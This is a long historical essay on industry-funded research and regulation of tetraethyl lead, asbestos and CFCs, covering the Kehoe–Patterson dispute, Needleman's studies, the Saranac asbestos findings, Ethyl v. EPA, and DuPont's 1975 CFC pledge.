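A typical American's body held 200 milligrams of lead or more. Patterson checked this figure against the amounts of chemically related metals in the body. He also estimated how much lead people absorbed each day, and Caltech's magazine published those estimates in the article *Lead* in October 1965.

| Source | Natural conditions (micrograms absorbed a day) | United States, 1965 (micrograms absorbed a day) |
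|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Tobacco, 1½ packs a day | none | 10 |

Patterson's choice of words was as important as his calculations. He wanted researchers to call the amounts Kehoe measured "typical" and to reserve "natural" for the amounts that existed before human pollution, since the presence of lead in most people's blood did not make it harmless.

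Patterson also found gaps in the logic of the balance studies. Kehoe had not directly measured how much lead his volunteers inhaled and absorbed. He inferred it from the fact that they excreted slightly more lead than they swallowed. This inference assumes that all the inhaled lead leaves the body, which was part of what Kehoe had to show. Even a perfect balance would not prove safety, because lead can damage cells as it passes through the body. Patterson also considered the threshold circular, because occupational doctors had defined lead poisoning as the illness they saw in heavily exposed workers and then observed that people with less lead did not have it.

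Kehoe disputed the estimate, objecting that Patterson had left out elements that did not fit his pattern. He had reviewed the paper for the *Archives of Environmental Health* and recommended publication, partly so that Patterson would "display these faults", but he also wrote that the issue could not be "swept under the rug". The documents show a real scientific dispute over the estimate and no suppression of it. Patterson was reasoning by analogy, and in 1965 a careful reader could have doubted the factor of 100. Patterson's later work on ancient human remains, deep-sea fish and Greenland ice provided stronger evidence for his argument.

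In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson recalled that a group from Ethyl had visited him and tried to "buy me out through research support". He said he then lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that Caltech trustees tried to have him dismissed. This is Patterson's own account, and the order of events does not prove the motive. If he was right about the motive, the industry was trying to control which research people did, which would not have required hiding any results.

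### The hearings of June 1966

Kehoe and Patterson testified within a week of each other before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air pollution. Surgeon General William Stewart had already told the subcommittee that low exposures to lead might have subtle but serious effects, especially on children and pregnant women, and that some studies had suggested a link between lead and mental retardation.

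Kehoe disagreed. He said that no other problem in air pollution had been studied so intensively "and with such definitive results", and that the matter was "in no sense urgent". His colleagues had looked for people with dangerous exposures among garage mechanics, traffic policemen and others, and had found no poisoning that they could attribute to lead in the general environment. He also pointed to thirty years of observations in industrial plants, where his team had detected no injury from lead in workers who stayed within the safety limits. He acknowledged that these observations were not absolute proof, but thought they were good evidence.

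Kehoe was less dogmatic than Needleman's quotation of him suggests. Needleman portrays him as a man of unlimited confidence and has him answer the question "But you are certain?" by citing his unrivalled experience. In the U.S. Senate transcript, Kehoe's answer begins "Not certain about it", and he adds that he is describing probabilities and that there are "observations yet to make". He still saw no reason to reduce the lead in gasoline while researchers made those observations.

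Kehoe applied a different rule to substitutes. Muskie asked him whether health would favour using a completely non-toxic replacement for TEL, if one existed. Kehoe would not accept the assumption at first. As a matter of principle, he said, "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment", because there could be unknown effects. Touart and Hamilton had asked for much the same treatment of TEL in 1925. The distinction had some basis, since by 1966 TEL had a long record of use and a new additive would have none. But that record existed only because Ethyl had sold TEL before studying the public.

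Muskie also read out a comment that a physician named Heimann had made at a Public Health Service symposium the previous December. Heimann thought it extremely unusual in medicine for a single small group to do all the research in an area, and he wanted other laboratories to repeat and extend it. Kehoe conceded that some of the work might be worth repeating, but argued against it because the experiments were very expensive. He expected the same results, telling Muskie, "It will be confirmed, I can assure you."

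The following week Patterson contested Kehoe's claim that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased, citing a separate sampling network that showed a rise. He also compared blood lead levels of 17 micrograms per 100 grams in cities with 11 outside them, and attributed the difference to the air. Above all, he rejected the idea of a sharp threshold, saying that an organism responds to a poison along a continuum and that classical lead poisoning is only one end of it.

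The main question was whether such milder effects existed, and in 1966 hardly anyone had studied it properly. Harriet Hardy, a specialist in occupational medicine, knew of studies of children harmed without recognisable poisoning. But Kehoe's surveys had looked for sick adults, and nobody had compared intelligence across large numbers of apparently healthy children with different amounts of lead in their bodies. This is the clearest case of research that nobody did. The Public Health Service shares the blame, because it left the subject to industry in 1926.

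Industry scientists kept much of their influence for a few more years. When the National Academy of Sciences studied airborne lead for the Environmental Protection Agency, its consultants included Kehoe, as well as one employee of Ethyl and several of DuPont. The Academy left out Patterson and other prominent researchers who were worried about lead. A DuPont scientist wrote the draft section on disease in adults. According to Needleman, the 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that air with less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre raised people's blood lead levels.

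### Needleman and the children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and child psychiatrist, looked for the effects that Kehoe's definition of poisoning excluded. Teeth store lead for years, whereas blood lead mainly reflects recent exposure. Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth shed by first- and second-graders in two towns near Boston and measured the lead in the dentine, the hard layer under the enamel. None of the children had a diagnosis of lead poisoning.

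*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) then compared 58 children from the high end of the dentine lead range with 100 from the low end. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on a standard intelligence test and did worse on measures of speech processing and attention. The researchers examined 39 other variables, and none could explain the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels, and reported more distractibility and similar problems as dentine lead rose.

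A four-point drop in score makes little difference to one child. But if a whole population's scores fall by four points, many more children drop below the level at which they need special help, even though no doctor could show that lead was the cause for any particular child.

The psychologist Claire Ernhart, a critic of the study, told Education Week (1992) that Needleman had excluded data from about 100 children and had not adequately controlled for other influences on intelligence. These objections were reasonable because the study was observational, its two groups differed in social background as well as in lead, and choosing whom to exclude can change a result. Ernhart acknowledged receiving about $60,000 a year in research money, for some six years, from a group linked to the lead industry. According to an opinion column hostile to Needleman, Fox News' *Integrity in Science Award Is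 Neither*, the Department of Justice had hired him for a toxic waste case in which the defendant retained Ernhart and another critic, Sandra Scarr.

In 1991 the dispute led to an accusation of scientific misconduct against Needleman. His employer, the University of Pittsburgh, investigated at the request of the National Institutes of Health, and Needleman won the right to an open hearing. The federal Office of Research Integrity then reviewed the case. Education Week (1994) reported that the office found errors in the published accounts but, like the university's hearing board, no scientific misconduct. The Fox News column quotes severe criticism, including the university's phrase "deliberate misrepresentation" and a federal comment that some results were "difficult to explain as honest error". But Valley News' *Pediatrician exposed dangers of lead poisoning* (2017) reports that the federal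 investigators did not find that the mistakes had affected his ultimate conclusions.

The methodological criticism counts as honest disagreement, even if some of the critics had industry money, because Ernhart's objections were testable and the inquiries confirmed some faults. The misconduct charge was not upheld. Other researchers settled the scientific question by studying more children with better methods, and found effects at lower and lower levels of lead.

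### Asbestos: what the inspectors found

The first evidence on asbestos came from people who did not work for manufacturers. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among the dusty trades in the inspectorate's annual report for 1898. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Deane wrote that where the dust hung in the air, it had proved harmful, "as might have been expected".

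In 1906 a London physician, Montague Murray, told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died with scarred lungs. The man had said that ten people worked in his room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray had only the patient's word for this. Someone could have checked it against the factory's wage books, but apparently nobody did. Murray thought that better dust control had made new cases less likely. For the next two decades nobody did the necessary research either, so no company had to conceal anything.

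The inspectorate finally carried out a proper survey in 1928 and 1929. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 asbestos workers, and Charles Price, an engineering inspector, studied how to control the dust. They published their report in 1930. Merewether later chaired Kehoe's first lecture on lead, in 1960.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with lung fibrosis | Share |
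|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 363 | 95 | 26% |

The steady rise in disease with years of exposure is hard to explain except by the dust. The true rates were probably higher, because Merewether examined only people still at work and so missed those who had died or become too ill to continue. If he had examined only workers with less than five years in the trade, he would have found no disease, as the first row of the table shows. The Ohio study that cleared leaded gasoline in 1926 had followed drivers with little more than two years of exposure.

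### The Simpson letters and the Saranac contract

After 1930, asbestos companies could no longer say that nobody knew the dust caused lung disease, but some tried to limit how many people heard about it. In 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, an American trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, whether she could now publish something about asbestosis, reminding him that she had kept silent at his request. Simpson forwarded the question to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, and commented that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity".

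The letters, which later became evidence in lawsuits, show that executives knew of the disease and wanted to keep it quiet, but not that anyone hid a scientific result. Physicians could already read about asbestosis in medical journals and in Merewether's report. Workers who handled the fibre were much less likely to read these, so a trade magazine's failure to mention the disease mattered more for them.

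The next episode did involve hidden results. In 1936 Johns-Manville, Raybestos-Manhattan and other companies agreed to fund animal experiments by Leroy Gardner, director of the Saranac Laboratory in New York State and a leading expert on dust diseases. Brown set out the terms in a letter. The results would be "considered the property of those who are advancing the required funds", and the sponsors would decide whether, how far and in what form to make them public. Gardner would submit any manuscript for their approval before publication.

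In 1943 Gardner sent Brown an outline of his findings, including the unexpected result that nine of 11 mice that had inhaled long asbestos fibres had developed lung tumours. Gardner knew this was weak evidence, because the experiment had no proper controls for cancer and the strain of mice might have been prone to tumours anyway. He suggested leaving the result out of the report until he could repeat the experiment, and asked the National Cancer Institute for money, but it turned him down. He died in 1946 with the question unresolved.

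His successors then drafted a report that mentioned the tumours. In 1948 the sponsors reviewed the draft and insisted on removing the references to cancer, and the results the laboratory published in 1951 omitted the tumours. Gardner's own caution was a fair reason not to announce that asbestos caused cancer, but it didn't justify withholding an uncertain result from other scientists, who could have repeated the experiment with controls. By 1951 they would also have had good reason to repeat it, because Merewether had reported in 1949 that 13 percent of Britons who died with asbestosis also had lung cancer, ten times the share among people who died with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust.

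Sponsors with less control over the research could not always stop publication. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported 11 lung cancer deaths among 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dustiest parts of a British asbestos factory. Fewer than one death would have been expected at national rates. Doll published the findings over the objections of Turner Brothers Asbestos, which owned the factory and had supplied the records.

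### Selikoff and the union records

Some reassuring evidence was simply mistaken. In 1946 Walter Fleischer, Philip Drinker and their colleagues reported on 1,074 men who installed pipe insulation in naval shipyards. They found only three cases of asbestosis and judged the work relatively safe. But about 95 percent of the men had done it for less than ten years, and all three cases were among the few who had done it for more than 20 years. The researchers published these figures, but many readers evidently missed the weakness, and the study reassured people about insulation work for years.

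Irving Selikoff, a physician in New Jersey and New York, got around both the short exposures and the companies' control of records. Insulation workers moved from one building site to another and had no single employer, but their union kept a list of members. With the pathologist Jacob Churg and the statistician E. Cuyler Hammond, Selikoff traced the 632 men on the New York and New Jersey lists at the end of 1942 through the end of 1962.

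They published the results in 1964 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Of the 632 men, 255 had died. Cancers of the lung or its lining had killed 45. Based on death rates for American men of the same ages, between six and seven such deaths were expected. Four men had died of mesothelioma. Cancers of the stomach, colon and rectum had caused 29 deaths, against about nine expected.

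The comparison with all American men did not adjust for smoking, so researchers could still dispute how much of the excess was due to asbestos alone. But smoking by itself could hardly explain a sevenfold excess, and it does not cause mesothelioma. Researchers later disagreed in good faith about the size of the risk, specifically whether chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, is less likely to cause mesothelioma than other forms.

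Selikoff's method needed only a list of names, death certificates and published mortality tables, all of which existed well before 1964. A similar study in the 1950s would have had fewer deaths to count but might still have detected the lung cancers. The companies had no legal duty to do one, and nobody else had thought to ask the union for the names.

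## Ethyl Corp. v. EPA and the removal of lead

At the 1925 conference, Yandell Henderson had asked for a law that would let a federal agency at least investigate substances like TEL. Congress went much further in 1970, when Section 211 of the Clean Air Act allowed the new EPA to control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency first had to consider all the available medical and scientific evidence, but the Act set no standard for how strong that evidence had to be.

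The makers of lead additives argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. The EPA thought a significant risk of harm was enough. They disagreed about the standard of proof rather than the burden of proof, since the EPA had to justify its rule on either reading.

### The 1973 phase-down

The EPA took almost three years to write its rule. Its proposal of February 1972 rested on a threshold of 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. After heavy criticism the agency dropped the threshold, concluding that it was virtually impossible to say exactly how much airborne lead endangered health. It argued instead that exhaust added to the lead people already got from food, water and paint, and was the easiest source to reduce. In October 1973 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the agency 30 days to reach a decision. The final rule, released on 28 November, required refiners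 to cut the average lead content of their gasoline in steps over five years, to 0.5 grams per gallon.

As a warning level the EPA chose 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, half of Kehoe's threshold for poisoning. It then used Kehoe's own data to estimate how much lead in the air would bring a person to that level. The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) sets out the calculation. One of Kehoe's volunteers had swallowed 600 micrograms a day, twice his normal intake, and his blood had reached 40. Since adults absorb about a tenth of the lead they swallow, he was absorbing about 60 micrograms a day. An ordinary diet accounts for 20 to 30 of those, so another 30 to 40 from the air would have the same effect. The EPA assumed that a man breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbs 30 percent of the lead in it. At 5 micrograms per cubic metre,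 a level found in parts of several large cities, he would absorb

20 × 5 × 0.30 = 30 micrograms a day.

The EPA openly called its argument about children a hypothesis. Lead from exhaust settles into dust, and dust in residential parts of cities averaged 1,636 parts per million of lead, compared with a usual range of 2 to 200. About half of children between one and three eat things that are not food, including dirt, so they could be expected to absorb some of this lead. The EPA accepted that peeling paint was still the main cause of outright lead poisoning in children.

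### The majority's reasoning

Ethyl, DuPont and other manufacturers and refiners challenged the rule. In December 1974 a D.C. Circuit panel set it aside by two votes to one, holding that the EPA had misread the statute and lacked the evidence to support its conclusion. Courts did not all rule this way at the time. The Environmental Law Reporter's 1975 comment *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* noted that in the same week another appeals court had in effect made the vinyl chloride industry prove that it could not meet a new workplace limit.

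The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the lead case and upheld the rule five to four in March 1976. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented on the panel, wrote for the new majority. He started from the ordinary meaning of "endanger", reasoning that a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes untouched, so a law against danger must allow action before any injury. Another section of the same Act applied only to pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, and Wright assumed that Congress had chosen the different words on purpose. The House had also passed a version requiring "specific findings" from the scientific evidence, but Congress dropped that requirement from the final law.

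Ethyl had a fallback argument, that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected this too. In his view danger has two components, probability and severity, and a small chance of a great harm can be as dangerous as a large chance of a lesser one. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this means that a regulator may act when

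p ≥ k ÷ H,

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its severity and k is a constant that sets how cautious the law is. If one harm is ten times as severe as another, a tenth of the probability is enough. But the court gave no value for k and no way of measuring H, and the cost of the restriction does not appear in the test at all. It tells a regulator which way to lean without saying how far.

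The companies also wanted the EPA to show that lead from exhaust was dangerous "in and of itself". Wright answered with the example of a person who gets 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from food and another 30 from air. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is. Under Ethyl's reading, no agency could regulate either source. Wright compared that reading to measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill swallowed by someone attempting suicide.

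Wright took a similar view of the evidence. No single study proved the EPA's case, and he did not think one had to. The agency could combine many inconclusive studies and draw conclusions from "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", though not from hunches or wild guesses.

The court reviewed only whether the EPA's decision had a rational basis in a record of more than 10,000 pages, not who was right about lead. Wright said that the court might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate lead on the same record. The ruling therefore allowed the EPA to act on a significant risk but left it almost as free not to act.

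### The dissent and the dispute over science in court

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who had written the panel's opinion, dissented with two colleagues. By 1976 he thought the dispute over the statute's wording was mostly semantic, and he agreed that the EPA could take other sources of lead into account. But he wrote that "all true risk assessment is based on facts and nothing else", and he wanted evidence that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant hazard.

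Some of Wilkey's criticisms were strong. The largest survey, which the EPA had supported, tested 1,935 people in seven cities and found three at or above the warning level. Another study tested Los Angeles taxi drivers who breathed 6.1 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. Their blood averaged 24.6 micrograms, which is hard to reconcile with a calculation that air containing less lead could raise a man's blood level to 40. When the EPA looked for a link between lead in air and lead in blood, it discounted the seven-city survey for not adequately accounting for other sources of lead. Wilkey pointed out that two of the studies the EPA preferred had the same fault.

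Wilkey also objected to how the EPA had gathered its evidence. Scientists at other federal departments had criticised both earlier versions of the agency's health case. Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, saw "no firm evidence at this time" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. The third version relied on new studies, and no health agency commented on it before the EPA issued the rule. In one of these studies, researchers in Newark found no significant link between traffic and children's blood lead in May 1973, then found one by November after adding more children. The majority answered that the EPA had put the new studies in a public file in time for comment. Wilkey replied that nobody could tell from a huge, badly indexed file which studies the agency meant to use.

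His argument about proof was weaker. He held that the best evidence of future harm was past harm, and that 50 years of leaded gasoline should have produced evidence of it. But hardly anyone had looked for mild effects in children, and Needleman's study of baby teeth was not published until three years later. A fourth dissenter, Judge George MacKinnon, accepted that the Act was strongly precautionary but wanted "some showing" of danger with a basis in fact. He would have sent the rule back to the EPA for public comment and a better explanation.

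Two judges in the majority disagreed about whether courts should examine such evidence. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that scrutiny of mathematics and science by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He wanted courts to insist on good procedure, so that scientists and the public could find the errors. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges already learned the technical background they needed in patent cases. He argued that Congress had delegated broad powers to agencies on the understanding that courts would check their use, and that a court that approved a decision without understanding it would be performing a charade. "Restraint, yes, abdication, no", he wrote. The case partly supports both judges. The panel had overreached by weighing the studies for itself, as Bazelon feared, but only a close reading of the studies exposed the EPA's uneven treatment of them.

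### Reserve Mining and the 1977 amendment

Wright relied heavily on the 8th Circuit's 1975 decision in *Reserve Mining Company v. United States of America*, usually cited as *Reserve Mining v. EPA*. The company processed iron ore on the shore of Lake Superior and dumped the waste in the water. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and Duluth and other towns got their drinking water from the lake. A federal water-pollution law allowed action against pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons".

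The evidence was weaker than the evidence on lead. Inhaled asbestos causes cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowed fibres do. A study of long-time residents found no fibres in their bodies, and animal experiments gave ambiguous results. Asbestos workers had higher rates of digestive system cancer than other people, and one theory was that they swallowed some of the fibres they inhaled. The court found this "acceptable but unproved" theory enough to justify a reasonable medical concern, and ordered the company to stop dumping.

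The court did not order the company to stop at once. The plant produced 12 percent of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *compromise on taconite*, and the judges considered the danger neither imminent nor certain. They gave the company a reasonable time to move its dumping to land. Weak evidence of danger thus justified a slower remedy, much as the EPA chose to reduce lead in steps.

*Reserve Mining* may have been a false positive. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that studies begun by Selikoff and others in 1973 did not confirm any serious threat from Duluth's water, although results that early could not rule out cancers that take decades to appear. The decision also gave Wright less independent support than he suggested, because the Eighth Circuit had taken much of its reading of "endangering" from his own dissent in the first lead ruling.

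Congress adopted Wright's reading in 1977, when it rewrote section 211 and several parallel provisions to cover emissions that, in the EPA administrator's judgment, cause or contribute to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The reference to judgment meant that the EPA did not have to rely only on proven facts, and "contribute to" meant that lead from exhaust did not have to be dangerous by itself. This is still the endangerment standard for air pollution. Under other statutes, courts later required more from agencies before they could restrict benzene and asbestos.

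### Catalytic converters

Lead was removed from gasoline to protect catalytic converters as well as health. Car makers planned to use converters to meet new limits on other exhaust gases, but lead coats the catalyst and ruins it. In January 1973 the EPA used a separate clause of section 211, on additives that damage emission controls, to make many filling stations sell unleaded gasoline. That rule needed no finding about health. Most cars from the 1975 model year onward had converters, so sales of leaded gasoline would have shrunk as older cars were scrapped, even if Ethyl had won in 1976.

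Some officials suspected that the health argument was an afterthought. Merlin DuVal, an assistant secretary for health, told the EPA that the agency had already decided on other grounds and now wanted to know whether a health hazard "could be invoked" to speed things up.

The EPA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the planned cut in lead came from the health rule and how much from the switch to unleaded gasoline. An earlier draft of the rule limited leaded gasoline to 1.25 grams of lead per gallon. The final rule restated this as an average of 0.5 grams over all gasoline, including unleaded. The two limits are equivalent only if 60 percent of gasoline is unleaded (0.40 × 1.25 = 0.5). If leaded gasoline started at about 2 grams per gallon, roughly the level of the early 1970s, the switch to unleaded would reduce the average to 0.8 grams, and the health limit would reduce it further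 to 0.5. The health rule would then account for a fifth of the planned cut. If the health limit is counted first, lowering leaded gasoline from 2 to 1.25 grams, it accounts for half.

The health rule probably explains less than half of the decline in lead up to the early 1980s. The EPA postponed the rule's last step to 1980. Because the limit was an average over all gasoline, refiners could also put more lead in each leaded gallon as sales of unleaded gasoline grew. The agency ended this in 1982 by limiting leaded gasoline to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. After that, health rules accounted for a larger share of the decline.

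### What happened to blood lead

The second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey happened to be collecting blood from Americans aged six months to 74 years while the amount of lead in gasoline was falling. According to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the average blood lead level fell 36.7 percent between February 1976 and February 1980, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre. The average fell in both sexes and in every race and age group.

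Researchers tested other explanations for the drop. The survey had visited different places at different times, so a change in the mix of seasons, regions, incomes or city dwellers might have produced a false trend. None of these accounted for the drop, neither did laboratory error or chance, and changes in exposure to lead from paint or food seemed unlikely to explain it. The clearest environmental change was the reduction in gasoline lead. The Cry Wolf Project (1983), an advocacy group that collects industry predictions about regulation, puts that reduction at 50 percent over the same years.

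If gasoline caused the whole drop in blood lead, and its contribution fell in proportion to gasoline lead, then gasoline supplied nearly three-quarters of the lead in Americans' blood in 1976 (36.7 ÷ 50 = 0.73). That share is high enough to suggest that another source was declining too. But even half of it would be far more than the companies had conceded in court, where they argued that people absorbed too little lead from the air to justify a rule. This evidence could appear only after the lead content of gasoline fell. Catalytic converters caused much of that fall, so the evidence might have appeared even if the court had struck down the health rule.

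By 1985 the EPA could estimate the costs and benefits of a further cut in lead. It proposed to lower the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 to 0.1 grams per gallon by January 1986, and published its analysis.

| Effect of the cut in 1986 | Billions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5.9 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 0.9 |
| Less medical care and special schooling for children | 0.6 |
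| Less of other pollutants | 0.2 |
| Better fuel economy | 0.2 |
| **Total benefits** | **7.8** |
| **Cost of extra refining** | **0.6** |

The largest figure was the least certain because the research linking lead to blood pressure was new, and the EPA did not rely on it to justify the rule. Without it, the benefits were still about three times the cost. The estimate for children was conservative because it left out the earnings they would lose through lower intelligence. The table includes other pollutants because some drivers were ruining their catalytic converters by using cheaper leaded fuel. Section 211 did not require the EPA to show that benefits exceeded costs, but the result made the cut in lead much easier to defend in an administration that wanted less regulation.

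### Aviation fuel and the standard in 2026

The United States ended the sale of leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. Georgia Tech's *lead reductions* notes that bone stores lead and releases it into the blood for years, so people's exposure continued after sales ended.

Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, most of it in the United States. Many of their engines need high-octane fuel because knocking can destroy an engine in flight. According to the pilot Stathis Papaefstathiou (2026), in *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a 100-octane unleaded fuel for the entire piston fleet in 2022, but only four airports sold it four years later. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from these aircraft endangers public health. The finding opens the way to regulation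 but does not itself restrict any fuel. The final US transition plan of July 2026 keeps 2030 as the goal for unleaded fuel but leaves the detailed schedules open, according to Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*. The FAA's deputy administrator had called the timetable aggressive a few days earlier.

The endangerment standard has had both its largest effect and its largest reversal in climate policy. In 2009 the EPA used it to find that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. DLA Piper's *EPA rescinds greenhouse gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency rescinded that finding and repealed all its greenhouse-gas standards for new motor vehicles. The EPA now holds that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles to protect the global climate. According to Nashashibi, in *EPA Rescinds Motor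 Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards*, the agency relied on its reading of the Act and on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

Massachusetts, California and others challenged the rescission in the D.C. Circuit in March. Their case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026). In September the EPA also repealed its 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed to drop the remaining ones, which led to more lawsuits (Jones, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*, 2026).

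The courts could uphold the rescission without raising the standard of proof, because the EPA says it is based on the reach of the law, not the strength of the evidence. The 1977 wording is still in force, and no court has overruled *Ethyl*. But *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) weakened one basis for that decision. Wright gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger", whereas in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves. An agency that wants to act before harm is proved now depends more on what Congress wrote.

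## DuPont's reversal on CFCs

DuPont made tetraethyl lead (TEL) for General Motors in the 1920s, and in 1975 it was still fighting the EPA's lead rule in the D.C. Circuit. It was also the world's largest producer of CFCs, sold as Freon. In June 1975 the company promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop. Kehoe made a similar offer about leaded gasoline in 1925, but it never led to the product's withdrawal. DuPont's pledge is therefore the better case for studying what makes a manufacturer keep such a promise.

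### The theory and its early estimates

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and found that nearly all of the roughly one billion pounds released until then were still there (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Molina and Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that these gases would reach the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up. Lubkin (1975) reported in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* that scientists thought one chlorine atom could react with about a thousand ozone molecules before it became bound in hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Another reaction can then release the atom to destroy more ozone.

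In September 1974, Science News' *Freon* reported Rowland's first forecast, that a tenth of the ozone layer would be gone within 50 years if CFC production kept growing by 9 percent a year. Several other groups soon ran their own models, and their results agreed within a factor of about two. A new measurement of one reaction rate then made the predicted loss about 1.4 times larger, and later measurements of two other rates roughly halved it. Rowland considered the net change unimportant and stood by a forecast of an eventual 7 to 13 percent loss if releases continued at the 1972 rate.

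Nobody could check these figures by measuring ozone in the atmosphere. The loss that CFCs should already have caused by 1975 was 2 percent at most, while ozone at middle latitudes varied by about 10 percent from day to day in winter. Over the Northern Hemisphere, ozone had risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970 and had since fallen by about 2 percent, probably for natural reasons. CFCs also rise so slowly that ozone would go on thinning for ten years or more after the last release. In July 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel pointed out that by the time anyone measured a loss directly, it would be too late to avoid larger ones.

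### The pledge of June 1975

DuPont at first stressed the lack of observations. Its vice-president Raymond McCarthy told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative", with no concrete evidence behind it. The Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large companies, likens this to GM's assurance in the 1920s that car exhaust from leaded gasoline could not poison anyone. However, GM's research director denied a danger that hardly anyone had looked for, whereas McCarthy denied that there was evidence. He was right that nobody had observed any ozone loss by 1974, though the laboratory chemistry was evidence of a kind.

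On 30 June 1975 DuPont ran an advertisement covering almost a full page of the *New York Times*. Lubkin quotes its promise in *Physics Today*: if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer, DuPont was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". DuPont added that no experimental evidence yet supported the ozone-depletion theory, and that even if the theory was right, there would be "no significant effect" during the "three years needed to develop definitive information".

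DuPont's offer was more specific than Kehoe's. The company named the kind of harm and how CFCs would cause it, and estimated how long the research would take. It also asked for "reputable evidence", which is less than proof. But it did not say who would judge the evidence or how much ozone depletion would count as a health hazard, and its three-year estimate was not a deadline. The estimate also did not account for the delay before CFCs deplete ozone. CFCs released between 1975 and 1978 would do most of their damage later, so a small effect during those years did not show that waiting was safe.

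Later accounts word the pledge slightly differently. Maxwell and Briscoe quote it as referring to "credible research" and a threat to "health or the environment", whereas the advertisement mentioned only health. The environmental group Greenpeace, in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's strategy, quotes the promise exactly as Lubkin does. Greenpeace also reports that DuPont's chairman called the theory "a load of rubbish" in a trade magazine two weeks later. That would be out of character for Irving Shapiro, the lawyer who had become chairman in 1974. Maxwell and Briscoe say he thought public resistance to environmental laws was counterproductive and preferred to help draft them.

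Unlike the lead industry, CFC makers did not control the research, so others could produce the evidence on which DuPont's promise depended. Nineteen CFC makers, six American and 13 foreign, paid for studies through a panel headed by a DuPont employee, and by the end of 1975 they would have committed $1 million to $1.2 million. Much of the industry's money went to university scientists. The US government spent $14.2 million on related research in the 1975 fiscal year, almost half of it through NASA.

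DuPont wanted sales to continue unless new evidence showed harm, but a federal task force had chosen the opposite default in the same month. It called the release of CFCs a "legitimate cause for concern" and thought restrictions would be necessary "unless new scientific evidence is found to remove the cause for concern". Agencies were to start writing rules if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed this assessment, and the restrictions could take effect by January 1978. DuPont's spokesmen warned that industries connected with CFCs added $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people.

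### Spray cans and the 1977 law

About half of all CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, went into spray cans, and customers began to abandon CFC sprays before any federal rule took effect. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York required labels on them. Federal agencies then proposed to ban all non-essential uses of CFCs in spray cans, and the ban took effect in 1978.

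Congress meanwhile gave the EPA a basis for going further. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, which extended Judge Wright's reading of "endanger" to other pollutants, also added a section on the ozone layer. It required the agency to regulate any substance that in the administrator's judgment "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if that effect might in turn reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. The EPA also had to consider feasibility and cost. Because the low standard applied to both the effect on the stratosphere and the resulting danger, the agency did not have to prove that CFCs were depleting ozone or that depletion was hurting anyone.

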